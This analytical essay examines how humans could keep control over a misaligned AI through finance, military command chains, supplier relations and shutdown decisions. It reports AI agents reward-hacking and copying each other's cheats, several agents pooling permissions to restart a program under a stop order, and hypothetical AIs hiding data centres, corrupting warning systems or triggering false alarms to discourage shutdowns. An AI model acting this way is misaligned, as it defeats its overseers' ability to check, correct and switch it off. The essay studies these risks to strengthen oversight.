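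An AI would rarely need an elaborate legal arrangement to control a company. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being, but it can't ensure that directors use their own judgment. Someone paid to sign whatever the AI drafts satisfies the rule. That person could also refuse to sign or talk to the police, so the AI would still depend on a human who might not cooperate.

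The simplest way for an AI to control money without owning it is to spend other people's. A person who connects an AI agent to a bank account or payment card still owns the money, and the law generally treats the agent's purchases as that person's own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a promise its website chatbot had made, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. This liability gives people a reason to watch their agents. But an AI with access to a million accounts could direct a great deal of money, and a ban on legal personhood for AIs would not prevent it. Banks could freeze the accounts once they recognized the pattern, but it would be hard to recognize if each payment looked like something the customer might have wanted.

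Cryptocurrency can be held without a bank, and whoever has the secret key to a wallet can move the coins in it, whether or not the law recognizes them as the owner. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, but its human creator looked after the wallet. An AI that held its own key would control the coins without legally owning them. A judge could award the coins to someone else, but nobody could collect them without the key. The authorities would have a better chance of stopping the AI when it tried to buy chips or rent servers with the money, because a court can order the sellers to refuse.

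## Intelligence and military command that run on AI

A judge who orders companies not to sell chips to an AI depends on police to enforce the order and, in the worst case, on soldiers. Soldiers are a counterweight only if their leaders know what is happening and somebody carries out the leaders' orders. In a modern armed force, information passes from sensors to analysts, who tell commanders what they think it means. Staff officers work out the options, a commander picks one, and the order goes over a network to the units that carry it out. AI now has a part in most of these steps.

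| Step | What AI does now | What a faulty or hostile AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Picks out vehicles, ships and launches in images and radar data | Miss something, or report something that isn't there |
| Analysis | Combines many sources and flags possible targets | Give leaders a false picture |
| Options | Ranks targets and suggests weapons | Leave out the best option |
| Decision | Supplies the information; a person usually approves | Lead the person to approve a mistake |
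| Order | Helps defend the networks that carry messages | Delay, alter or block the order |
| Execution | Steers some drones for part of their flight | Ignore the order or attack something else |

An AI wouldn't need to control the whole chain. If it could hide its data center from the analysts, no commander would think of attacking it, and soldiers willing to obey would receive no order.

### Targeting in the Iran war

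American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and running operations. The number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month. On the first day, the forces struck an average of about one target every 86 seconds. If a team needed two hours to check a target properly, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take about 83 teams working around the clock. Planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so nobody had to judge each one in 86 seconds, but information about a target prepared in advance can go out of date.

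That seems to have happened in Minab, a town in southern Iran where American missiles hit a primary school on the first day. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation into the strike, which killed more than 150 people, 123 of them children. According to Bloomberg, an internal Pentagon inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed.

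People still dispute how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence.

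Who made the final decision matters more for assigning blame than for whether people can control a force that uses AI. If Petraeus is right, a person approved the strike and the approval prevented nothing, probably because that person relied on the same outdated record as everyone else. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person can check the facts another way. Time matters too. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had mostly worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

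The United States is preparing to use many more machines at the last step of the chain. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of November 30, 2026, orders the new command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command would put the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters, and each service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Congress must authorize such a command, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

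The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, but it doesn't specify who will decide when those systems fire. A single headquarters could enforce the same rules on human control across the whole force. But it could also buy the same software for every drone, so that one flaw would affect them all.

### The supplier's influence over the model

An army that uses an AI model also depends on the company that trained the model. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and in March Hegseth excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

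In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25. The law covers the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. During oral argument, one judge in the majority had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

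The legal question is still open. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a parallel designation, calling the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the California court had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

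Whatever the courts decide about Anthropic, every AI supplier influences how its models behave, and no customer can yet determine a model's aims by inspecting its weights. A contract can allow officers to request any lawful use, but it can't guarantee that the model will comply. A misaligned model could pass every acceptance test and still fail to cooperate when officials tried to shut it down.

The ruling also exposes a conflict between two safety goals. Commanders want a system that never refuses a lawful order during an operation, while people who worry about coups by human leaders want one that refuses unlawful orders. Both goals depend on restrictions trained into the model, so an army that demanded a model without any would lose the protection against unlawful orders.

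### Checks that fail together

Armed forces guard against mistakes by checking important judgments several times. How much this helps depends on whether the checks are independent. If three checks each miss an error 1 percent of the time, and their misses have nothing to do with one another, all three miss it with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million cases. Safety engineers have a simple way to allow for common-mode failure. Suppose that each check fails with probability p, and that a fraction β of those failures have a cause that disables every check at once. With n checks, the chance that all of them fail is then

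βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

If each of three checks fails 1 percent of the time (p) and one tenth of those failures (β) come from a shared cause that disables all three, the chance that all three fail together is 0.001 plus less than one in a million, or about one in a thousand. That is about a thousand times higher than if the checks failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All of two checks fail | All of three fail | All of five fail |
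|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Extra checks add very little once their failures share a cause. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets on a daily list are wrong, and each check misses 1% of the wrong ones. Three independent checks would let a wrong target through about once every 137 years. If a tenth of each check's failures had a cause common to all three, a wrong target would get through about every 50 days.

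Several checks can fail for the same reason even when no AI is involved. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that none of the databases officers used to validate targets had its correct location. Checking several databases therefore could not catch the mistake.

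Using AI at every step could make this problem worse. If the same model reads the images, ranks the targets and reviews the ranking, its three judgments may share most of their errors. Models from different companies may also share errors, because they may have been trained on much the same text and images and may all use the same military database. The formula also assumes that failures are accidents. If copies of a misaligned model did all the checking and worked toward the same result, β would be close to one, and three checks would be no more useful than one.

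AI systems that start out independent can lose that independence when they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test. Of the agents that ran on the main model and worked alone, 7 percent cheated anyway. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions. Of these, 4 percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94 percent did when it showed that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

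If three agents each cheat independently 4 percent of the time, all three will cheat in about one in 16,000 cases. If each cheats 94 percent of the time, all three will cheat in 83 percent of cases. The two calculations use the same agents with the same instructions and differ only in what the agents have seen.

Catching the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning from an honest teammate, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. Once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents copied it despite a warning.

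These were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the networks, the cheating also stopped when agents moved to a second problem, where none of 3,055 cheated. The study is good evidence that AI agents can influence one another, but weak evidence about whether military systems would pass on anything as serious as disobedience. It does suggest an easy precaution, having each AI checker give its verdict before it sees anyone else's.

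### Groups of agents and a stop order

Reviewers can also approve every AI agent separately and miss what the agents could do together. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, imagine a government that has lawfully ordered a high-risk AI program to stop. Five AI agents help run the military computers the program was using, each with a narrow job such as scheduling work or defending the network. Sahoo and Shenk worked out by hand what the agents' permissions would allow. Starting from normal conditions, no agent could defeat the stop order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups, counting single agents, could restart the program.

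Every action in these cases was within some agent's permissions. Splitting the permissions among five agents gave no protection in the model, because the group could do whatever one agent holding all of them could do. None of the four emergency powers in the model was enough to defeat the order by itself, even with all five agents active, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations were. Each dangerous pair came from two different offices, so officials who reviewed only their own office's request would have seen no problem.

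Sahoo and Shenk invented this system and ran no code or experiments. Their agents follow fixed rules and neither learn nor plan. The fraction 10 in 31 therefore doesn't estimate how often a real stop order would fail, and nobody has shown that any military network has the same weakness. But the model proves that checking agents one at a time can miss a failure that needs several of them, so that method of approval is unsafe to rely on.

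Their main recommendation is to test all the agents' permissions together before approving any of them. They would also record a stop order where the agents can't change it, and make it block restarts as well as halt running copies. Officials would need their own monitoring and logins that don't pass through the agents. Emergency powers would expire unless someone other than the holder renewed them. A computer that could not confirm that a program was allowed to run would leave it off.

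That last rule could be harmful in a war, because a failure in the confirmation system would also keep legitimate programs switched off, perhaps including ones that defend against missiles. Sahoo and Shenk accept that some safeguards could make a force less resilient under attack.

### What AI adds to warning and defense

An army that kept AI out of intelligence would also have problems. Satellites and drones collect far more images than people can examine, and incoming missiles leave very little time to think. The Belgrade bombing was a terrible mistake made without AI by people using old records. Software that compared every target with a recent image might have caught that error and the one at Minab. After the Minab strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following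 Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work well if the verifying system has newer information than the system it checks.

AI systems could also help humans defend against a rogue AI. They might notice a factory using more electricity than its stated products require, or find an intruder in a military network before the intruder does any damage. Lee's hope that somebody would detect a secret arms program is more plausible if software examines every large building site on Earth each week.

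Whether AI improves warning of an attack by a rogue AI depends on which AI runs the warning system. Suppose that human analysts miss 10 percent of attacks and an AI misses 2 percent, that their errors are independent, and that either can raise the alarm. Together they would miss 0.2 percent of attacks. But if the AI that runs the warning system is also the attacker, it can withhold the alarm, and the miss rate returns to the analysts' 10 percent.

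| Who is watching | Share of ordinary attacks missed | Share of attacks by the watching AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts only | 10% | 10% |
| AI only | 2% | 100% |
| Both | 0.2% | 10% |

These rates are invented, but the comparison favors adding AI to human analysts over replacing them. Using both costs more and produces more false alarms. The analysts also have to keep their skills and their access to the raw data, or they will perform much worse than in the table. A budget office that looked only at ordinary attacks might well decide that the analysts were no longer worth paying for.

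### Keeping people able to see and act

Human observers who don't rely on AI systems are valuable because an attacker has to deceive them separately. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009, showed the control room recordings of normal readings while the machines broke. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post, argues that an advanced AI could do the same to all the systems that experts use to monitor the world. But the false readings at Natanz didn't stop international inspectors from seeing that workers were replacing an unusual number of centrifuges, although the inspectors didn't know why.

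A reader of the post replied that an AI could not finish a takeover if people kept control of dangerous machines. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of weapons. But an AI could still deceive officers who fully control their missiles, so that they aim them at the wrong place or leave them unused because every screen looks normal.

Nuclear warning systems already have some protection against this. American officers try to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track missiles in flight. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live warning computers and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the sensor sites directly and found no missiles. If one AI processed the data from both kinds of sensor, officers could no longer treat the two as independent evidence.

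Buying AI from several suppliers also helps, although less than the number of suppliers suggests. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while the other models often copied. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models differ, but nobody can be sure in advance which will resist a particular failure. Using different models for the same judgment gives better protection than using one for images and another for planning, which leaves each step dependent on a single supplier.

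An army also has to be able to change suppliers. The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products allowed up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That is far too long if a model turns hostile, though it may be reasonable for a contract dispute.

Rules on human control could keep governments from giving up these checks to gain speed. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a broader agreement after the Shenzhen talks, but it is less firm. No written statement released afterwards mentioned it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

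Talks at the United Nations are moving more slowly. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write them. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones.

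Even a binding rule would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second in minutes. In 2023 the Pentagon required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Even a rule that did require approval would have permitted the Minab strike if Petraeus is right about it. The nuclear agreement is the most useful of these commitments because the decision is rare and leaders can practically keep people involved in it, but it would not stop an AI from frightening those people with a false warning.

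A country needs no agreement with its rivals to train its armed forces to work without AI. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because of fears that hackers could disable satellite navigation. Armed forces could likewise hold regular exercises in which staff plan an operation from raw images, send orders by courier or simple radio, and act without any AI. Staff would be much slower this way, and an army that could work only this way would probably lose to one that used AI well.

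But stopping a rogue AI might not require choosing targets quickly. It is hard to strike 1,000 targets in a day without AI, but much easier to send soldiers and electricians to ten known data centers. A fairly small force could keep that ability even if the rest of the military had lost it, as long as it had working vehicles, a trusted way to receive the order, and a paper list of the sites.

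## How reliance on AI raises the cost of switching it off

Soldiers with a paper list of data centers can switch off an AI only if somebody gives the order. That order causes more disruption as companies and governments embed the AI more deeply in their work. Relying on the AI also weakens several other counterweights. People lose skills they no longer use, their employers stop paying for manual backups, and anyone who makes a living from the AI has a reason to oppose a shutdown.

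Skills can fade within months when people rely on AI. Researchers in Poland studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Aviation has had a similar problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble.

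An unused backup looks like a waste of money. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "institutional debt" for the costs that firms and states put off when they neglect systems they will need later. A utility that dismisses its manual operators saves their wages this year and faces the consequences only if it needs them in a crisis. In *Load-Bearing*, a study of American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this to how utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. Utilities have stayed connected even though they have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

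Opposition to a shutdown could become organized. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees and their suppliers, with the money and political influence to defend the system they depend on. Its members wouldn't need to like the AI or know that it was dangerous. Jedlička adds that a technology can be hard to abandon even when it isn't the best one available, because people have already paid for it and built their routines around it.

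### How much relies on AI today

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. The share reporting that they had recently used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, so the later figures aren't comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That was slightly higher than businesses had expected. Between December and early May, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

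Large companies use AI more than smaller ones. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, averaged over six surveys, had reached 40.7 percent by October. Since October 19, following an executive order, the survey has asked about “Super Intelligence” instead, which may make later figures harder to compare.

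The evidence that firms rely on AI is much weaker than the evidence that they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of the American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, but the executives surveyed used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. They expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three.

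Tabarrok's figures are similar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent of American businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, so most firms would still have about as many people as before if AI disappeared. The figures don't measure whether those people could still do the work unaided, and the Polish doctors' results suggest some could not.

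Software companies are further along. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by early 2026 it put the share at about half. Engineers review this code, but after a shutdown they would have to maintain a lot of code they hadn't written. Companies are also giving more work to AI agents, which can complete increasingly long tasks on their own. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Nearly a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had what it considered a mature way of governing them.

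Investment creates another kind of reliance. Pendleton and colleagues describe hundreds of billions of dollars in expected private investment, concentrated in a few companies. A long shutdown would lose some of that money for the people who lent or invested it, including many who own the companies' shares only through a pension fund.

These figures suggest that only a small part of the world's output would stop if AI did today. Five percent is probably a generous guess, and half is a guess about a future in which firms have replaced much of their staff with AI.

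### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose leaders believe that an AI will cause a catastrophe with probability p unless they shut all AI down for a month. If the catastrophe would cost L and the shutdown would cost C, they should order it when

pL > C

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or just under $10 trillion in 30 days. If the catastrophe would destroy ten years' worth of output, the loss L is $1,200 trillion.

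| Share of output that stops without AI | Cost of a 30-day halt | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 trillion | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400 |
| 20% | $2 trillion | 0.16%, or 1 in 600 |
| 50% | $4.9 trillion | 0.4%, or 1 in 240 |
| 90% | $8.9 trillion | 0.7%, or 1 in 135 |

The probabilities don't depend on the exact size of the world economy, because a larger economy raises the cost of a shutdown and the loss from a catastrophe in proportion. They assume the shutdown would prevent the catastrophe. If it had only a 30 percent chance of doing so, the 0.4 percent in the table would become 1.4 percent.

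Raising reliance from 5 to 50 percent makes a shutdown ten times as expensive, but it would still be worth ordering if the risk of losing humanity were well below 1 percent. Many people would also value humanity at far more than ten years of output, which lowers the threshold further. By this arithmetic, reliance alone should almost never stop a sensible government from acting on a serious warning. Real governments would probably hesitate much more, mostly because the formula leaves out some costs and spreads others evenly over everyone.

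The formula counts money but not deaths. A month without AI would kill people if hospitals, water systems or food distribution depended on it, much as a long power cut would. Output also understates how much the economy depends on a few services. Utilities make up less than 2 percent of the American economy, but most of the rest can't operate without them. If AI ran only the power grid and people couldn't run it themselves, the last row of the table would apply.

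Losses could also continue after the halt ends. If output recovered steadily over the following 60 days, the total cost would double. But companies could make up some of the lost production later, as factories do after a strike.

False alarms are a harder problem. Leaders who acted at exactly 0.4 percent would order about 240 shutdowns for every catastrophe they prevented. Under the formula this is still worthwhile, since each shutdown does far less harm than a catastrophe, but voters would not accept it. After two or three months of lost wages with no visible danger, few politicians would order another halt, and an AI that understood this might benefit from setting off some of the false alarms.

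The people who decide whether to shut AI down may bear much of the cost and receive little of the benefit. Suppose an AI company would bear a tenth of the cost of a shutdown, and its executives count only a thousandth of the worldwide loss from a catastrophe as their own. The probability of catastrophe at which they would agree to a shutdown is then 100 times higher than it should be for the world as a whole. If half of output depends on AI, their threshold would be 41 percent instead of 0.4 percent. These shares are invented, but a bias in this direction is realistic, and a president facing an election has a milder version of the same problem.

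### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials would also have to estimate p and C in a hurry, and the RAND exercise about rogue AI agents suggests they might do it badly. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

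What participants wanted to do in the first half depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

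Participants saw these responses as incompatible, because a government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess could therefore waste the period when a shutdown would work best, or start a war. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

In every run, participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Companies would have to carry out much of the shutdown, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Participants wanted physical switches built into the machines, and backups for finance,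 food and health care. They also asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, but nobody could tell them, so they had to choose without a good estimate of C.

At least some participants in each run thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI. That may be right, and it gives a government another reason not to turn everything off. Participants in two runs argued about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

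Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The researchers also designed the scenario to expose gaps in American preparations, so it isn't surprising that participants found some. The exercise is still decent evidence that experienced people could find no ready plan. Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI. That gap narrowed in September 2026, when the two governments agreed on an AI communication channel.

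### When institutions stop needing people

The officials in the RAND exercise at least wanted to protect the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies might slowly lose their reasons to do so, even if no AI attacks anybody or plans to take power.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, so a government whose people can't work soon runs short of money. A ruler who neglects people's health and education ends up with a weaker economy and a weaker army.

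AI then becomes better or cheaper than people at most of these jobs. Companies replace their workers because rivals are doing the same, and states automate their offices and armies for similar reasons. Each replacement may be sensible by itself. But as tax revenue shifts from wages to AI companies, and machines replace soldiers who might refuse an order, governments lose their practical reasons to keep the public healthy, educated and content.

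Formal controls can weaken next. People still vote, but politicians depend on AI systems to write and apply the laws, and on money from the companies that own those systems. People still choose what to buy, but they have less to spend. Culture changes too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch and provides more of their companionship. Losing control in one area makes the losses in others worse. Companies that grow richer can pay for political influence and get favorable laws, and a culture that admires efficiency makes this look like progress. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible, and that people might eventually be unable to secure what they need to live.

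This process changes whose losses count in the shutdown formula. An institution that runs on AI bears more of C each year, and if it no longer needs the public, it has less reason to care about the public's share of L. A shutdown could still be well worth it for humanity even if no institution able to order one wanted to.

Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a state doesn't need its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments spend heavily on subsidies and public jobs for citizens. The examples are better evidence about power, because the two monarchies share their oil money much more readily than their control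 over the state. Norway also became rich from oil but remained democratic, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. This supports the paper's advice to pass token taxes early, while governments still depend on the people who would benefit.

### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Some humans would still own the capital and live on its income, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50 percent. The critic therefore expects extreme inequality among humans, caused by market competition rather than a coup.

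The critic also asks how the most powerful people could lose power. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose control because of competition, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is technically aligned is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

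This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to the other eight billion people. It also depends heavily on what "aligned" means. An AI that does exactly what its owner asks will help that owner beat competitors and lobby officials, but it will warn of the long-term danger only if someone wants to hear about it. The critic describes a surprisingly convincing version of this problem, in which about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers, who come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down future risks. In this scenario, people who distrust AI start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

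The critic also argues that a gradual process gives people years to see what is happening, and that by then they would have better AI to help them respond. They would certainly know more, but the cost of reversing course rises while they learn, by a factor of ten if reliance goes from 5 percent of output to 50 percent. Waiting is a good strategy only if people's understanding grows faster than that cost, or if they keep the cost down in the meantime.

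Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that moves toward disaster without resisting, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind because AI threatens skilled professionals who know how to organize. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds.

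Machine-breaking is a less encouraging precedent than the objection suggests, since Jedlička concedes that its direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The textile workers' employers also still needed labor, which gave later unions some bargaining power that they wouldn't have against fully automated companies. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while strikes can still disrupt employers. Uneven adoption could also help, because a country that had kept its human staff could withstand a shutdown that its neighbors couldn't, and might send them people who remembered how to run things by hand.

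### Slow institutions and resilience

How much time people have before they come to rely on AI depends on how quickly institutions adopt it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential seriously but expect human and organizational change to set the pace more than AI's capabilities do. In their example, AI may find a new drug quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

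Business surveys fit well with the view that AI's effects spread slowly, since a quarter of American businesses use AI and employment has hardly changed. The pattern is weaker in the fields that matter most for a shutdown. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that the adoption of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. But institutions can move fast when they are at war or short of electricity. Less than a year after the paper appeared, AI was helping the American military choose targets in Iran, and Pendleton and colleagues now describe it as becoming essential to managing the energy grid.

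Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions that hold useful AI back, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars and AI legal advice. Their program would therefore increase reliance on AI, perhaps considerably. They would offset the danger with resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures. They call resilience the most neglected defense, and it would remain useful even if alignment failed or dangerous models became available to everyone.

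Resilience lowers C directly. Suppose half of output depends on AI, but people with manual backups could keep up 80 percent of that work during a shutdown. A 30-day halt would then cost $1 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion, and leaders could justify it at a risk of 0.08 percent. If the backups cost 0.1 percent of world output, or $120 billion a year, they would pay for themselves if the world needed a halt at least once every 33 years. Covering 80 percent is optimistic if people have forgotten how to work without AI, but backups for water, food and power alone would prevent most of the deaths.

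A company that pays for backups has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, but Jackson argues that it may still end up better off. He expects frequent AI accidents because agents act fast inside systems too complicated for anyone to predict, and he subtracts the damage from the gains. If one country gains 100 from AI and loses 30 to accidents, and a more careful one gains 85 and loses 10, the careful country is better off by 5. These numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning gives governments a selfish motive to prepare, which warnings about extinction have mostly failed to do.

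Frequent accidental outages would prompt only some of the right preparations. A hospital that loses its AI for an afternoon twice a year will keep paper forms and staff who can use them, but it may not plan for a month-long outage, or for a week when every supplier's AI is off at once. Regulators could require longer drills, as they already require banks to show they could survive a severe recession. Pendleton and colleagues want utilities and governments to act now, before reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive. Most American businesses haven't cut staff because of AI, so for now they could run such a drill with people who remember doing the work themselves.
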